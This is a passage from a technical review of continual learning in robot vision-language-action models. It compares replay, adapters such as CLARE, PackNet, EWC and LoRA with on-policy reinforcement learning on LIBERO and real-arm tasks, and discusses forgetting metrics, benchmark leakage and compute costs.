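Penalties and distillation discourage harmful changes to shared weights but still allow them. *PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) prevents them altogether. After the network learns a task, the program removes a fixed share of that task's weights, typically the 50% or 75% with the smallest absolute values. It briefly retrains the remaining weights to recover lost accuracy, then fixes them permanently. When the network learns the next task, it uses the fixed weights but changes only the removed ones. A mask records which weights belong to which task. To perform an old task, the program switches off every weight that was added later, which restores the old network exactly.

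The loss of accuracy comes from the pruning. When Mallya and Lazebnik removed 75% of the weights from an ImageNet classifier, its error rose from 28.4% to 30.9%. The error stayed at 30.9% while the network learned to classify birds, cars and flowers. With Learning without Forgetting, adding the same three tasks raised the ImageNet error to 39.2%.

PackNet has fewer weights left to train for each new task. If each task keeps a quarter of the weights available to it, the tenth task can train only 7.5% of the network. Someone must also specify which task the robot is performing so that PackNet can apply the right mask. Römer and colleagues tested PackNet on LIBERO without these task labels and measured an NBT of 41 to 67 percentage points. The missing labels probably explain much of that forgetting, since the fixed weights preserve an old skill only when the weights trained for later tasks are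 switched off.

CLARE, which Römer and colleagues published in January 2026, addresses both problems by adding new weights for each task and choosing between them automatically. Its base is a VLA of about 200 million weights, which stays fixed. Selected layers can each hold several adapters. An adapter compresses the layer's input $x$ into a short list of numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, and expands the result back to full size:

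$$A(x) = W^{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\text{down}}x)$$

The policy adds this to the original layer's output. To choose an adapter, CLARE trains a discriminator for each task in each of these layers. The discriminator is an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it. Because it trains on the features of only one task, it rebuilds those well and unfamiliar ones badly. Its reconstruction error on the features $x$ is

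$$e_j(x) = \lVert x - D_j(x)\rVert$$

Learning a new task takes four steps:

1. Run the new demonstrations through the policy and measure how well each existing discriminator rebuilds their features.
2. Add an adapter to each layer where the features look unlike those of every earlier task.
3. Train only the new adapters to reproduce the demonstrated actions.
4. Fix the adapters and train a new discriminator in every selected layer.

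The discriminators come last because training an adapter in an early layer changes the features that reach later ones.

When the robot is working, each layer computes the reconstruction errors of all its discriminators and uses the adapter linked to the smallest. Here is an invented example for one layer of the household robot:

| What the robot sees | Dishwasher error | Coffee machine error | Adapter chosen |
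|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 0.28 | 0.60 | Dishwasher |
| Coffee machine | 0.70 | 0.11 | Coffee machine |
| Dishwasher, with the coffee machine in view | 0.32 | 0.25 | Coffee machine (wrong) |

In the last row, the dishwasher skill is intact, but the robot doesn't use it. A test would record this as forgetting, although retraining the adapter would not fix it.

The mistake arises partly because the two discriminators have different normal errors. Suppose the dishwasher discriminator averages 0.30 on its own task, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the coffee machine discriminator averages 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.02. An error of 0.32 is then normal for the dishwasher, while 0.25 is far too high for the coffee machine. CLARE makes this correction when it decides whether to add an adapter, using the z-score

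$$z_j = \text{average of } \frac{e_j(x)-\mu_j}{\sigma_j} \text{ over the new demonstrations}$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the discriminator's error. In the last row of the table, the corresponding scores for that single moment are 0.4 and 7.5, which would favour the dishwasher. But CLARE's routing rule uses the uncorrected errors. It also has no way to reject every adapter. In front of an unfamiliar appliance, with errors of 0.9 and 0.8, it would still run the coffee machine adapter.

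CLARE lets a new task reuse an earlier task's adapter in a layer if the z-score for that earlier task is below a threshold. If the robot learns to open an oven and its demonstrations have average errors of 0.42 for the dishwasher and 0.55 for the coffee machine, the z-scores are 2.4 and 22.5. With a threshold of 2.5, the oven is similar enough to the dishwasher to reuse its adapter. CLARE still trains an oven discriminator in that layer and links it to the dishwasher adapter. Without this discriminator, the robot might use a later task's adapter when it returned to the oven, and the deeper layers would receive features they had never trained on. If no layer needs a new adapter, CLARE adds one to the earliest layer anyway, because Römer and colleagues found that every task needed at least some new weights.

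Raising the threshold from 0 to 20 cut the number of adapters for ten simulated tasks from 60 to 16, with only slightly lower success and almost no forgetting. But the experiment on a real arm used a threshold of zero, so practically every new task received new adapters, and the results give little evidence about sharing adapters between tasks.

The position of the adapters mattered more. On LIBERO's long tasks, the success rate averaged over new and old tasks throughout training was 75.1% with adapters in the layer that prepares images and instructions, and 41.8% with adapters in the layers that generate movements. NBT on three LIBERO suites was between 0.3 and 1.9 percentage points, so the router must usually have chosen suitable adapters on those suites.

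### Small updates and learning from attempts

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also trains a small number of weights. It writes the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, so training changes about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the number in $W_0$. After training, the program can add $BA$ to $W_0$, so the network keeps its original size and needs no router. Unlike CLARE's adapters, this merged update affects every task.

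With behaviour cloning, LoRA barely reduces forgetting. Römer and colleagues trained a LoRA update for each LIBERO task in turn and merged it into the model. Forgetting, measured by NBT, was between 72 and 91 percentage points, compared with 75 to 95 when they trained the whole model.

In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) got a very different result when they replaced cloning with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns only from attempts made by its current policy. The robot attempts a task eight times from the same start and receives a reward of one for each success and zero for each failure. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes the actions in successful attempts more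 likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

Hu and colleagues tested sequential fine-tuning with this recipe on three LIBERO suites, with five training tasks each. NBT, which they calculated from the final tests alone, was 0.3, 1.0 and −2.4 percentage points. When they added EWC on LIBERO-Spatial, final success fell from 81.2% to 66.1%. There was almost no forgetting for EWC to prevent, so it mainly restricted new learning.

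They attribute the low forgetting to the combination of the large pretrained VLA, LoRA and on-policy learning, and tested this on LIBERO-Spatial by removing one component at a time. Figures are percentages, except NBT, which is in percentage points. The first column follows from their reported averages.

| Version | Success just after learning | Success at the end | NBT | Success on five untrained tasks |
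|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 81.4 | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Cloning instead of reinforcement learning | 92.9 | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| Small network instead of the VLA | 22.2 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 40.0 | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |

The VLA started with 56.9% success on the training tasks and the small network with 66.8%. The small network's NBT looks modest only because training on the first task had already ruined its performance on the others, and it never relearned them well.

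#### Why on-policy learning might help

Cloning pushes the policy towards the demonstrated actions, however unlikely the robot was to choose them before. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen actions the robot already tries. Suppose a robot grips a mug by the handle in 60% of attempts, by the rim in 39% and around the body in 1%. Only the rim and body grips work for a new task, and the demonstrator always uses the body grip. Cloning moves all the probability to the body grip, which the robot almost never used. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens the rim grip, because nearly all the robot's successes come from it.

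The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from the old one $\pi_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The cloned policy has a divergence of $\log(1/0.01)$, or 4.6. The closest policy that always succeeds uses the rim 97.5% of the time and the body 2.5%, with a divergence of 0.92. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that on-policy learning favours such nearby solutions, and support this with experiments on language and robot models. They found that forgetting depended on the KL divergence measured on the new task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites their correlation as $R^2 = 0.96$.

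That correlation doesn't explain why a small change in behaviour on the new task should protect behaviour on old tasks that the robot no longer practises. The version without LoRA also used on-policy learning but still forgot severely. Hu and colleagues conclude that on-policy learning alone is not enough for VLAs.

In their clearest ablation, a robot trained by cloning learned each task better than one trained by reinforcement learning, but then forgot most of what it had learned. This result agrees with Römer and colleagues' separate experiment with LoRA and cloning.

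#### Why pretraining and LoRA might help

Hu and colleagues begin their explanation for the large model with the fact that two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so an update for one task should rarely disturb another. But random directions in the small network's 12 million dimensions would also be nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of only 0.0003, so size alone can't explain why the small network failed. Gradients from real tasks aren't random, as the toaster oven showed.

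They also measured the overlap directly, with a quantity they call Fisher energy:

$$E_F(g) = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,g_i^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the new task and $f_i$ is the importance of weight $i$ to the pretraining tasks, scaled so that the largest value is one. The result is high when new training changes weights that mattered before. It averaged 0.02 for the VLA and 0.16 for the small network. This fits their explanation, but importance is scaled separately for each model, so one extremely important weight in the VLA would lower its whole score. The two networks differed in design and pretraining as well as size, and the ablation can't separate the effects of these differences.

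Hu and colleagues found evidence against the idea that LoRA reduces forgetting because its low-rank updates change the model in fewer directions. At rank 512, LoRA's update spread over about 303 independent directions per layer, close to the 325 of full training, yet its forgetting score (NBT) was 0.6, compared with 40.9 for full training. They point out that full training changed some layers in far more directions than others, and suggest that these uneven changes overwrite old knowledge.

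A simpler possibility is that full training changed the weights too much. Its update was about ten times as large as the rank-512 update, as measured by the nuclear norm, one measure of total size. Hu and colleagues used the same learning rate for both, and a rate that suits LoRA may be too high when every weight can change. The success rate fell to 7.3%, far below where it started, which looks more like unstable training than ordinary forgetting. A run with a lower learning rate would help distinguish the two.

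Hu and colleagues argue that LoRA doesn't also limit new learning here, because a success-or-failure reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt. Five tasks with 10,240 attempts each provide at most about 51,000 bits, and the LoRA update has around 100 million weights to store them. A demonstration contains far more information, since it specifies an action at every step.

#### Where the recipe could fail

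If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the robot learns nothing. Hu and colleagues avoided this by first training each model on some demonstrations and choosing tasks it could already sometimes perform. A robot facing a completely unfamiliar appliance might never succeed by chance.

All of these experiments took place in simulation. On a real robot, the number of attempts would also be a problem. Each attempt could last up to 512 steps, so at 20 steps a second, 10,240 attempts would take up to 73 hours for one task, not counting the time to reset the scene.

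The five tasks in the ablations were also very similar. Each involved picking up a black bowl and putting it on a plate, and only the bowl's starting position changed. Results were similar in other simulators and in a sequence of 30 tasks, but none of the main training sequences included a pair of tasks like opening and closing the same toaster oven. Policies that generate movements by refining random noise, as π0 does, often needed tighter limits on the update, such as a lower LoRA rank.

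### What stays behind

None of these methods has to replay old demonstrations, but most keep something else from earlier tasks:

| Method | Kept for learning the next task | Needed to perform an old task |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | The old weights and an importance value for each | The current model |
| Learning without Forgetting | A copy of the latest model, or its outputs on the new data | The current model, and which outputs belong to the task |
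| PackNet | Fixed weights and a record of which task owns them | The model, its mask and a task label |
| CLARE | The base model, adapters, discriminators and their normal errors | All of these, but no task label |
| LoRA with on-policy learning | The current model | The current model and the written instruction |

In CLARE's experiments on a real robot arm, the discriminators that recognised each task contained more weights, and so took more memory, than the adapters they selected to perform it.

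EWC also has to calculate its importance values from the old data before that data is deleted. A household that buys a pretrained robot without its training data can't calculate them for the skills the robot came with. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari agent still used replay, because it kept a separate buffer of recent experience for each game it recognised. Its scores therefore don't show how well EWC would work in a robot that stored no experience.

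## Which approach retains skills better?

In early 2026, three groups of researchers compared replay with rehearsal-free methods in robots and reached different conclusions. One found that replay nearly eliminated forgetting, while EWC barely reduced it. Another found that CLARE's adapters outperformed replay in simulation and on a real robot arm. The third found that sequential fine-tuning by on-policy reinforcement learning did at least as well as replay. The groups trained different models on different kinds of data, which accounts for much of the disagreement.

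### Three results that seem to conflict

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* tested π0 and GR00T N1.5 on ten tasks learned in sequence from demonstrations. Replay used the largest buffer, about 20% of the old data. Each cell below shows the success rate in percent, most likely just after learning, followed by NBT in percentage points.

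| Policy and suite | Sequential fine-tuning | EWC | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-Object | 91.0 / 69.6 | 91.0 / 60.8 | 89.8 / −0.7 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 64.4 / 56.2 | 62.2 / 54.3 | 58.6 / −7.0 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-Object | 96.4 / 75.2 | 82.6 / 76.6 | 96.2 / 0.4 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-10 | 85.2 / 75.8 | 81.6 / 72.8 | 83.6 / 8.2 |

EWC reduced π0's forgetting by less than nine points. A penalty that is too weak would produce this result, because EWC then behaves almost like sequential fine-tuning, and the paper doesn't report the penalty strength $\lambda$. But a weak penalty doesn't explain GR00T's result on LIBERO-Object well. EWC lowered success there by 14 points and forgetting stayed as high as before, so the penalty seems to have impaired new learning without protecting old skills.

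Römer and colleagues also trained on demonstrations, but with a much smaller policy of about 200 million weights. Their main measure is the area under the success curve (AUC). To calculate it, they average each task's success rates from just after the policy learns the task and from every later test, then average the results across tasks. A policy must therefore both learn tasks and retain them to get a high AUC.

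| Tasks | Sequential fine-tuning | Replay | CLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 22.4 | 60.5 | 75.1 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 26.7 | 76.0 | 89.3 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 27.7 | 77.6 | 87.4 |
| Five tasks on a real arm | 23.8 | 51.1 | 63.3 |

The real tasks were putting a bowl on a plate, stacking a bowl on three others, putting a moka pot on a stove, closing a drawer, and putting a Lego block in the drawer before closing it. At each test, the robot made ten attempts at each task it had learned. In the final test, it succeeded in 20 of 50 attempts with replay and 32 of 50 with CLARE. Chance variation between attempts would rarely produce a gap this large. However, only the simulated results are averages over several training runs, so a second training run on the real arm might give a different result.

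The scores for single tasks are much noisier. CLARE's success rate with the moka pot went from 20% to 50% and then to 30% as the robot learned later tasks, although the adapters for the pot never changed. The router may have chosen different adapters, but chance is enough to explain the changes. Five successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 24% to 76%. CLARE's NBT of −2.9 on the real arm is therefore not good evidence that old skills improved.

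Hu and colleagues compared the most methods on a single model, the seven-billion-weight OpenVLA-OFT. The robot learned five tasks per suite by reinforcement learning. This table gives final success in percent, with NBT in brackets:

| Method | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 81.2 (0.3) | 93.2 (1.0) | 89.8 (−2.4) |
| Replay of demonstrations | 80.2 (0.6) | 88.8 (4.5) | 88.8 (−0.2) |
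| Dark experience replay | 73.4 (4.7) | 89.1 (0.8) | 87.6 (0.7) |
| Separate adapter for each task | 79.6 (0.0) | 92.4 (0.0) | 88.4 (0.0) |
| EWC | 66.1 (0.7) | 82.6 (0.1) | 86.6 (0.8) |
| All tasks together | 85.8 | 95.7 | 90.5 |

Sequential fine-tuning scored only one point higher than replay of demonstrations on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-10, which is within the variation between three training runs. Only the 4.4-point gap on LIBERO-Object is clear. The separate adapters had zero forgetting by design, because the program always switched on the right adapter for the task. CLARE's router has to choose the adapter based on what the robot sees.

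Joint training outperformed sequential fine-tuning by 0.7 to 4.6 points. In three settings where the gap was about five points, Hu and colleagues closed it by doubling the training on each setting's weakest task.

### Why the rankings differ

Both cloning studies tested replay on LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-10, so their results can be compared. Each cell again gives success just after learning, then NBT. The figures for π0 and GR00T are averages over several runs, so they differ slightly from the single figures for LIBERO-10 above.

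| Suite | Replay, 200M policy | Replay, π0 | Replay, GR00T | CLARE, 200M policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 92.7 / 20.9 | 87.9 / 1.9 | 94.0 / 0.7 | 88.0 / 0.9 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 94.4 / 25.1 | 73.2 / −0.5 | 94.3 / 2.3 | 89.7 / 0.3 |
| LIBERO-10 | 76.6 / 22.7 | 56.3 / −6.8 | 82.0 / 5.9 | 75.0 / 1.9 |

GR00T with replay learned new tasks better than the small policy did with CLARE, and its NBT was at most four points higher. CLARE's advantage over replay in one small policy is therefore weak evidence that adapters would beat replay in a large VLA.

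Model size may partly explain why replay worked worse in the small policy. Huihan Liu and colleagues trained several versions of π0 from scratch with replay. Forgetting (NBT) fell from 11.0 points with about 18 million weights to −5.2 with about 650 million. But a version with about 97 million weights, half the size of the CLARE policy, had an NBT of only 6.3 points, so size alone probably doesn't explain a loss of 21 to 25 points.

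Pretraining also differed. Römer and colleagues used image and text encoders trained on internet data, but the rest of their policy was trained on only 90 short LIBERO tasks before the sequence began. π0 and GR00T were pretrained on large and varied collections of robot data. GR00T's researchers also froze its vision and language parts and trained only the part that generates movements. Freezing can't fully explain why GR00T forgot little with replay, because the model still lost about 75 points without it.

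The replay settings may matter just as much. Both studies drew half of the training examples from old data, but Römer and colleagues don't report how many demonstrations they stored, and π0 forgot much more with a smaller buffer. The amount of training may have differed too. Römer and colleagues trained the adapters for each simulated task on 20,000 batches of 256 examples, while π0 was trained on 10,000 batches of eight, or one sixty-fourth as many examples. If the replay policy followed the same schedule as the adapters, it trained on each stored moment far more often than π0 did and was more likely to memorise the buffer.

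The source of the training data explains why sequential fine-tuning succeeded for Hu and colleagues and failed for the others. The version they trained by cloning forgot roughly as much as the robots in the other two studies. On-policy learning caused almost no forgetting, so replay had little to prevent. Their replay was also much weaker, with ten stored demonstrations and a weight of 0.03 on the replay loss. That weight was the best of several they tried, so stronger replay probably wouldn't have helped. But their result doesn't show that a robot trained by cloning can do without replay.

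Their robot also had less to learn, because it had already trained on some demonstrations from the same benchmark. On LIBERO-10 it succeeded 83.0% of the time before the sequence began, and training on the whole sequence added only 6.8 points. Refining a skill the robot already has should require smaller changes than learning a new one. The LIBERO-Object result is more informative, because success rose from 55.6% to 93.2% with only one point of forgetting.

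Adding more tasks seems to increase forgetting less than one might expect. Römer and colleagues also ran a sequence of 40 simulated tasks, testing each task ten times in each of three training runs. Replay's NBT was 23 points, about the same as with ten tasks, although performance on a few early tasks fell sharply. CLARE retained its skills throughout, as did Hu and colleagues' robot in its 30-task sequence.

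### How low forgetting can hide poor learning

NBT can make a method look better at preserving skills when the robot learned less in the first place. On LIBERO-Goal, Römer and colleagues found that the PackNet robot succeeded only 60.3% of the time just after learning a task, compared with 94.1% for sequential fine-tuning. It had less to forget, and its NBT was much lower, at 67.0 points against 95.3. Its AUC was also lower, at 10.5 against 26.7.

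A short calculation shows how the measures fit together. With $c_{k,k}$ as before for the success rate just after learning task $k$ of $K$, the average over that test and the $K-k$ later ones is

$$\mathrm{AUC}_k = c_{k,k} - \frac{K-k}{K-k+1}\,\mathrm{NBT}_k$$

If all tasks but the last lose the same amount, averaging over ten tasks gives roughly

$$\mathrm{AUC} \approx \text{success just after learning} - 0.71\times\mathrm{NBT}$$

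This comes to 26.4 for sequential fine-tuning on LIBERO-Goal, almost exactly the reported figure, and 12.7 for PackNet, which is a little high because PackNet's tasks did not all lose the same amount. PackNet gained about 20 points from lower forgetting and lost 34 from poorer learning.

A buyer who compares only forgetting scores can also choose the robot that learned less when the scores are much smaller. Hu and colleagues tested RETAIN, a rehearsal-free method that adds only part of each update to the model, in this case half. On LIBERO-Object, its NBT was 0.8 points, slightly better than the 1.0 of sequential fine-tuning. But RETAIN improved the robot's average success by only 20.9 points over the whole sequence, little more than half the 37.6 points gained with sequential fine-tuning.

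NBT can also make a capable robot look unusually forgetful. With only ten stored moments per task on LIBERO-10, GR00T's NBT was 76.6 points and the small transformer's was 33.9. But GR00T had started from 85.1% success and the transformer from 36.7%, so both had lost around nine tenths of what they had learned. Huihan Liu and colleagues propose dividing each task's loss by its starting success:

$$\mathrm{NBT}_k^{\text{norm}} = \frac{\mathrm{NBT}_k}{c_{k,k}}$$

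This gives a score of 1 to any policy that forgets completely. It still doesn't measure failure to learn, since a robot that reaches 10% success and stays there scores 0, meaning no forgetting.

### Do the simulated results hold up?

Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tests overestimate how well VLAs retain skills. They give three reasons, which apply to the 2026 results to different degrees.

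#### The tasks are too similar

LIBERO uses one arm in one simulator, and each of the ten tasks in LIBERO-Object is to pick up an item and place it in a basket. Zhu and colleagues argue that testing on such similar tasks leads researchers to underestimate forgetting. They also report that sequential fine-tuning caused more forgetting on their real arms than in earlier simulations.

The wider set of results doesn't support that last claim. Their robots lost 69 to 81 points, while in simulation π0 and GR00T lost 56 to 76 points and the CLARE policy lost 75 to 95 after sequential fine-tuning with demonstrations. *RIFAR* (2026) reports an NBT of 84 to 99 points for Cosmos Policy, which builds on a video-prediction model with two billion weights. The metrics differ somewhat, but these simulation results don't make sequential cloning look safe. Similar tasks can also increase forgetting when they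 require opposite movements, as the tasks with real jars did.

The objection is stronger against the reinforcement learning result, because the five LIBERO-Spatial tasks differ only in where the bowl starts. Hu and colleagues tried to address this by moving the camera, changing the lighting or shifting the robot's base between tasks. NBT stayed between −0.5 and 0.6 points, and changing the task order also made little difference.

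They also trained π0 in RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator, on four more varied tasks: turning a sink spout, turning on the tap, closing a drawer and pressing a coffee machine button. NBT was −0.1, with a standard error of 2.1. But average success rose only from 18.9% to 29.5%, so this is weak evidence about how well the method would preserve a skill the robot had mastered.

CLARE's real-arm experiment used more varied objects and movements than LIBERO's tasks, including a heavy pot that swings when lifted and a drawer that takes considerable force to close. CLARE's advantage over replay therefore doesn't depend on those tasks being similar, although the experiment used only one arm in one laboratory.

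#### The model may have seen the test before

If a VLA's pretraining data included the benchmark, good retention might only mean that the model had already been trained on the tasks. Zhu and colleagues say that such overlap is common, but they don't show that the pretraining data for π0 or GR00T contained LIBERO.

Huihan Liu and colleagues started one version of π0 from a model pretrained only on images and text. With a 20% replay buffer, its average NBT over three suites was 1.6 points, and its success rate was 89.9%. The version also pretrained on robot data did about as well. Since the first version had no robot demonstrations to memorise in pretraining, replay's success with a large buffer does not depend on overlap with robot pretraining data. With ten stored moments per task, the version pretrained on robot data forgot less than the others on LIBERO-Object, and overlap could have contributed.

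In the other two studies, the researchers introduced the overlap deliberately. Römer and colleagues pretrained their simulated policy on LIBERO-90, which uses the same simulator and arm as the test tasks but has different goals. For the real arm, they used 1,000 demonstrations of other tasks from their own laboratory and 2,000 episodes from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. Replay and CLARE started from the same policy, so both benefited. CLARE may have benefited more, because its adapters make small additions to a fixed model and work best if that model already suits the surroundings. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would not start with a model pretrained on such similar data.

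Hu and colleagues' preliminary fine-tuning is the most direct case of overlap. It can't have prevented forgetting by itself, since the version trained by behaviour cloning started from the same model and forgot almost everything. But because of it, we don't know whether on-policy learning would preserve skills as well if the robot had to learn each task from nothing.

#### The robot gets information from future tasks

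The third objection concerns action normalisation, the rescaling of recorded movements that had such a large effect on the real arms. A common version uses the 1st and 99th percentiles of the recorded movements, $q_{0.01}$ and $q_{0.99}$:

$$\tilde a = 2\,\frac{a-q_{0.01}}{q_{0.99}-q_{0.01}} - 1$$

The network learns to output $\tilde a$, and the program converts it back into a movement $a$. Suppose the household robot's hand moves between −2 and 2 cm per step when it opens the dishwasher, and between −10 and 10 cm when it wipes the counter. An output of 0.5 means 1 cm with the dishwasher's range and 5 cm with the counter's. If the program switched to the counter's range, the hand would move five times as far as it should when opening the dishwasher and overshoot the handle. A test would record this as forgetting even if none of the network's weights had changed.

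One way to avoid the problem is to compute a single range from all ten tasks before training begins. This gives the robot information it couldn't have in a home, where nobody knows which tasks will come later. Zhu and colleagues say that both Huihan Liu's group and Hu's group did this. Neither group explains how it computed its ranges, so readers can't confirm this from the papers. Römer and colleagues don't explain how they computed theirs either. *FAN* (2026) says that continual learning methods for VLAs generally take their normalisation from ordinary training, where all the data is available at once.

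Zhu and colleagues avoided using data from future tasks by keeping the first task's range throughout, which worked better than giving each task its own. With separate ranges, the program also has to know which task the robot is performing to convert the network's outputs correctly. The researchers tried training with each task's own range and testing with the first task's, but this was bound to cause errors because the program then converts the outputs with a different range from the one used in training.

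This kind of leakage probably has little effect on the comparison between replay and EWC. From a future range, the robot can learn how far it will need to move but not what to do, and both methods presumably used the same range. The leakage could hardly explain a gap of more than 60 points in forgetting. Zhu and colleagues' robot also kept its skills with replay when they took the range only from the first task. None of these studies ran the same check on CLARE or the reinforcement learning recipe. The check may matter less for Hu and colleagues, whose model had already trained on demonstrations from the benchmark and so had probably learned more about the later tasks than it could from a range.

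Choosing settings after seeing the results can also leak information from future tasks. Hu and colleagues tried several strengths for replay and EWC and reported the best, but didn't tune sequential fine-tuning. This favoured replay and EWC, which still lost, so it strengthens their conclusion. Zhu and colleagues raised the replay frequency for their ten-task sequence after a lower frequency had failed. A household robot would go through its sequence only once, so its owner couldn't go back and choose a better setting.

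### The comparison that is still missing

Newer studies have compared additional methods but have not settled the question. *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) compares sequential fine-tuning, LoRA, EWC and Learning without Forgetting with replay of 20 demonstrations per old task, which it treats as the upper bound. *RIFAR* compares replay with EWC and PackNet. Neither includes adapters with a router like CLARE's, or on-policy reinforcement learning.

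None of these studies compares replay with automatically routed adapters in a large VLA that learns from demonstrations. Römer and colleagues expect CLARE to work in larger models but tested only the small policy. Huihan Liu and colleagues tested large VLAs, but their only rehearsal-free methods were EWC and sequential fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues used a large VLA and real arms but left adapters to future work.

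None of them starts from the same VLA and compares cloning that uses replay to reinforcement learning that doesn't. Hu and colleagues came close, but they did not test whether replay would have kept their cloned robot from forgetting. That robot learned each LIBERO-Spatial task better than the one trained by reinforcement learning, so it would have performed better at the end if replay had preserved its skills as well as it did for π0.

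A single experiment could answer both questions. It would train copies of one large VLA by cloning with replay, cloning with routed adapters, and on-policy learning with LoRA. It would use a real robot with a movement range fixed in advance, and the task sequence would include conflicting tasks, such as opening and closing the same toaster oven. Reliably distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 90% one takes about 200 attempts per method, or 40 on each of five tasks. The researchers would also have to repeat the training several times to rule out a lucky run.

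## What do storage and computation cost, and can generated data replace recordings?

Replay needs disk space for old recordings and extra training on them. For robots that learn from demonstrations, the disk space is cheap, but the extra training can require a lot of computation as tasks accumulate. In some cases, the recordings aren't available at all.

### How much space the recordings take

The 4,000 real-arm demonstrations that Zhu and colleagues collected take up 35 GB, an average of 8.75 MB each. The files must be heavily compressed, because one second of uncompressed images from the four cameras, at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second, would take up about 110 MB.

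At this size, a buffer with 20% of all the demonstrations would take 7 GB, and one with 2% would take 0.7 GB. The actual buffer of about 100 one-armed episodes takes less than 1 GB. A one-terabyte drive could store all 500 demonstrations for each of about 230 tasks, or 25 demonstrations for each of more than 4,500. Disk space is therefore a weak objection to replaying demonstrations, though it would be a stronger one for a robot that recorded video from its cameras all day.

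### Why computation is the tighter limit

With a replay frequency of 0.2, Zhu and colleagues' robot trains for 5,000 steps on each new task instead of 4,000. They call it prohibitive to retrain from scratch on all the data whenever a task arrives. If retraining takes 4,000 steps for each task in the data, it would take 160,000 steps when the fortieth task arrives and about 3.3 million over all 40 tasks, compared with a total of 199,000 for replay.

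That low figure assumes that a replay frequency of 0.2 is still enough after 40 tasks. At that frequency, each old task's share of the training batches would fall from 5% in the five-task experiment to about 0.5%. Raising this share to 2% would require a replay frequency of 0.78 and about 18,000 steps for the new task. Old tasks may not each need a fixed share, since many of them use the same movements. In Römer and colleagues' simulations, replay led to no more forgetting over 40 tasks than over ten, but half of the training examples came from old data, which doubles the number of steps.

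Training also needs far more memory than the buffer does. Training with Adam, the usual optimiser for such networks, requires storing four numbers for each weight: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes per number, the 2.7 billion weights of π0.5 need about 43 GB of graphics memory before the program loads any images, roughly 50 times the size of the one-armed buffer.

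A household robot probably won't carry the hardware needed for training, so it would have to train on a server. If the server keeps the buffer, the robot only has to upload its new demonstrations. If the robot keeps the buffer, it has to send the old recordings again for each new task, which would take about six minutes for 100 episodes at 20 megabits per second. That upload is short enough that where the recordings are stored matters mainly for privacy.

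Adapters avoid the extra training steps but increase the memory and computation the robot needs to run. CLARE's graphics memory grows by about 2% per task. If every task adds the same amount, 40 tasks would add 80%. Sharing adapters between tasks would reduce this growth, but not the number of discriminators. All the discriminators run whenever the robot chooses an adapter, so the computation for each movement also grows with the number of tasks. With replay, the finished policy stays the same size however many tasks it has learned.

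### Storing features instead of images

Latent replay means replaying encoded features instead of images. In *Lifelong Imitation Learning with Multimodal Latent Replay and Incremental Adjustment*, Yu, Tiezzi and colleagues (2026) use image and text encoders from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. For each stored moment, their buffer holds the features of the images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings, along with the demonstrated action. During later training, these features go straight into the last part of the network, which is the only part that still changes.

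The main benefit is that the encoders don't have to process the old images again. These are the estimated numbers of arithmetic operations for training on LIBERO-Goal:

| Training | Operations (× 10¹⁷) |
|---|---|
| No replay | 4.36 |
| Replay of images | 12.96 |
| Replay of features | 7.62 |
| Replay of features, one fifth of the buffer | 5.01 |

Storing features cut the extra computation for replay by an estimated 62%, but the true saving is probably nearer a third, because the estimate includes a backward pass through the whole network and frozen encoders don't need one. A smaller buffer also reduces computation, because the program trains on every stored moment in every pass through the data. Replay didn't slow the finished policy, which took about 76 milliseconds to choose an action on a data-centre GPU with or without it.

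The saving in disk space is less certain. Yu and colleagues say that features take much less space than images, but don't give the size of the original recordings. Their 188 MB buffer for LIBERO-Object holds the equivalent of five demonstrations per task. If the buffer covers all ten tasks, each demonstration takes about 3.8 MB. Zhu and colleagues' compressed recordings take only 2.3 times as much space, although each time step contains over 37 times as many pixels as LIBERO's usual two small images. Compressed video of the LIBERO tasks might well be smaller than the features.

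It's also unclear whether features prevent forgetting as well as images do. On LIBERO-Goal, latent replay had an NBT of 10 points, compared with 36 for ordinary replay, but the second figure comes from an earlier paper that used a different network. Yu and colleagues calculated the cost of replaying images in their own network but didn't report its success rate.

They also added a loss that keeps similar tasks apart inside the network. Let $g$ be the network's internal summary of a moment in the new task, and let $h_{\text{new}}$ and $h_{\text{old}}$ be the encoded instructions for the new task and a similar old one. With $d$ as the angle between two of these vectors, the loss is

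$$\max\big(0,\; d(g,h_{\text{new}}) - d(g,h_{\text{old}}) + \alpha\, d(h_{\text{new}},h_{\text{old}})\big)$$

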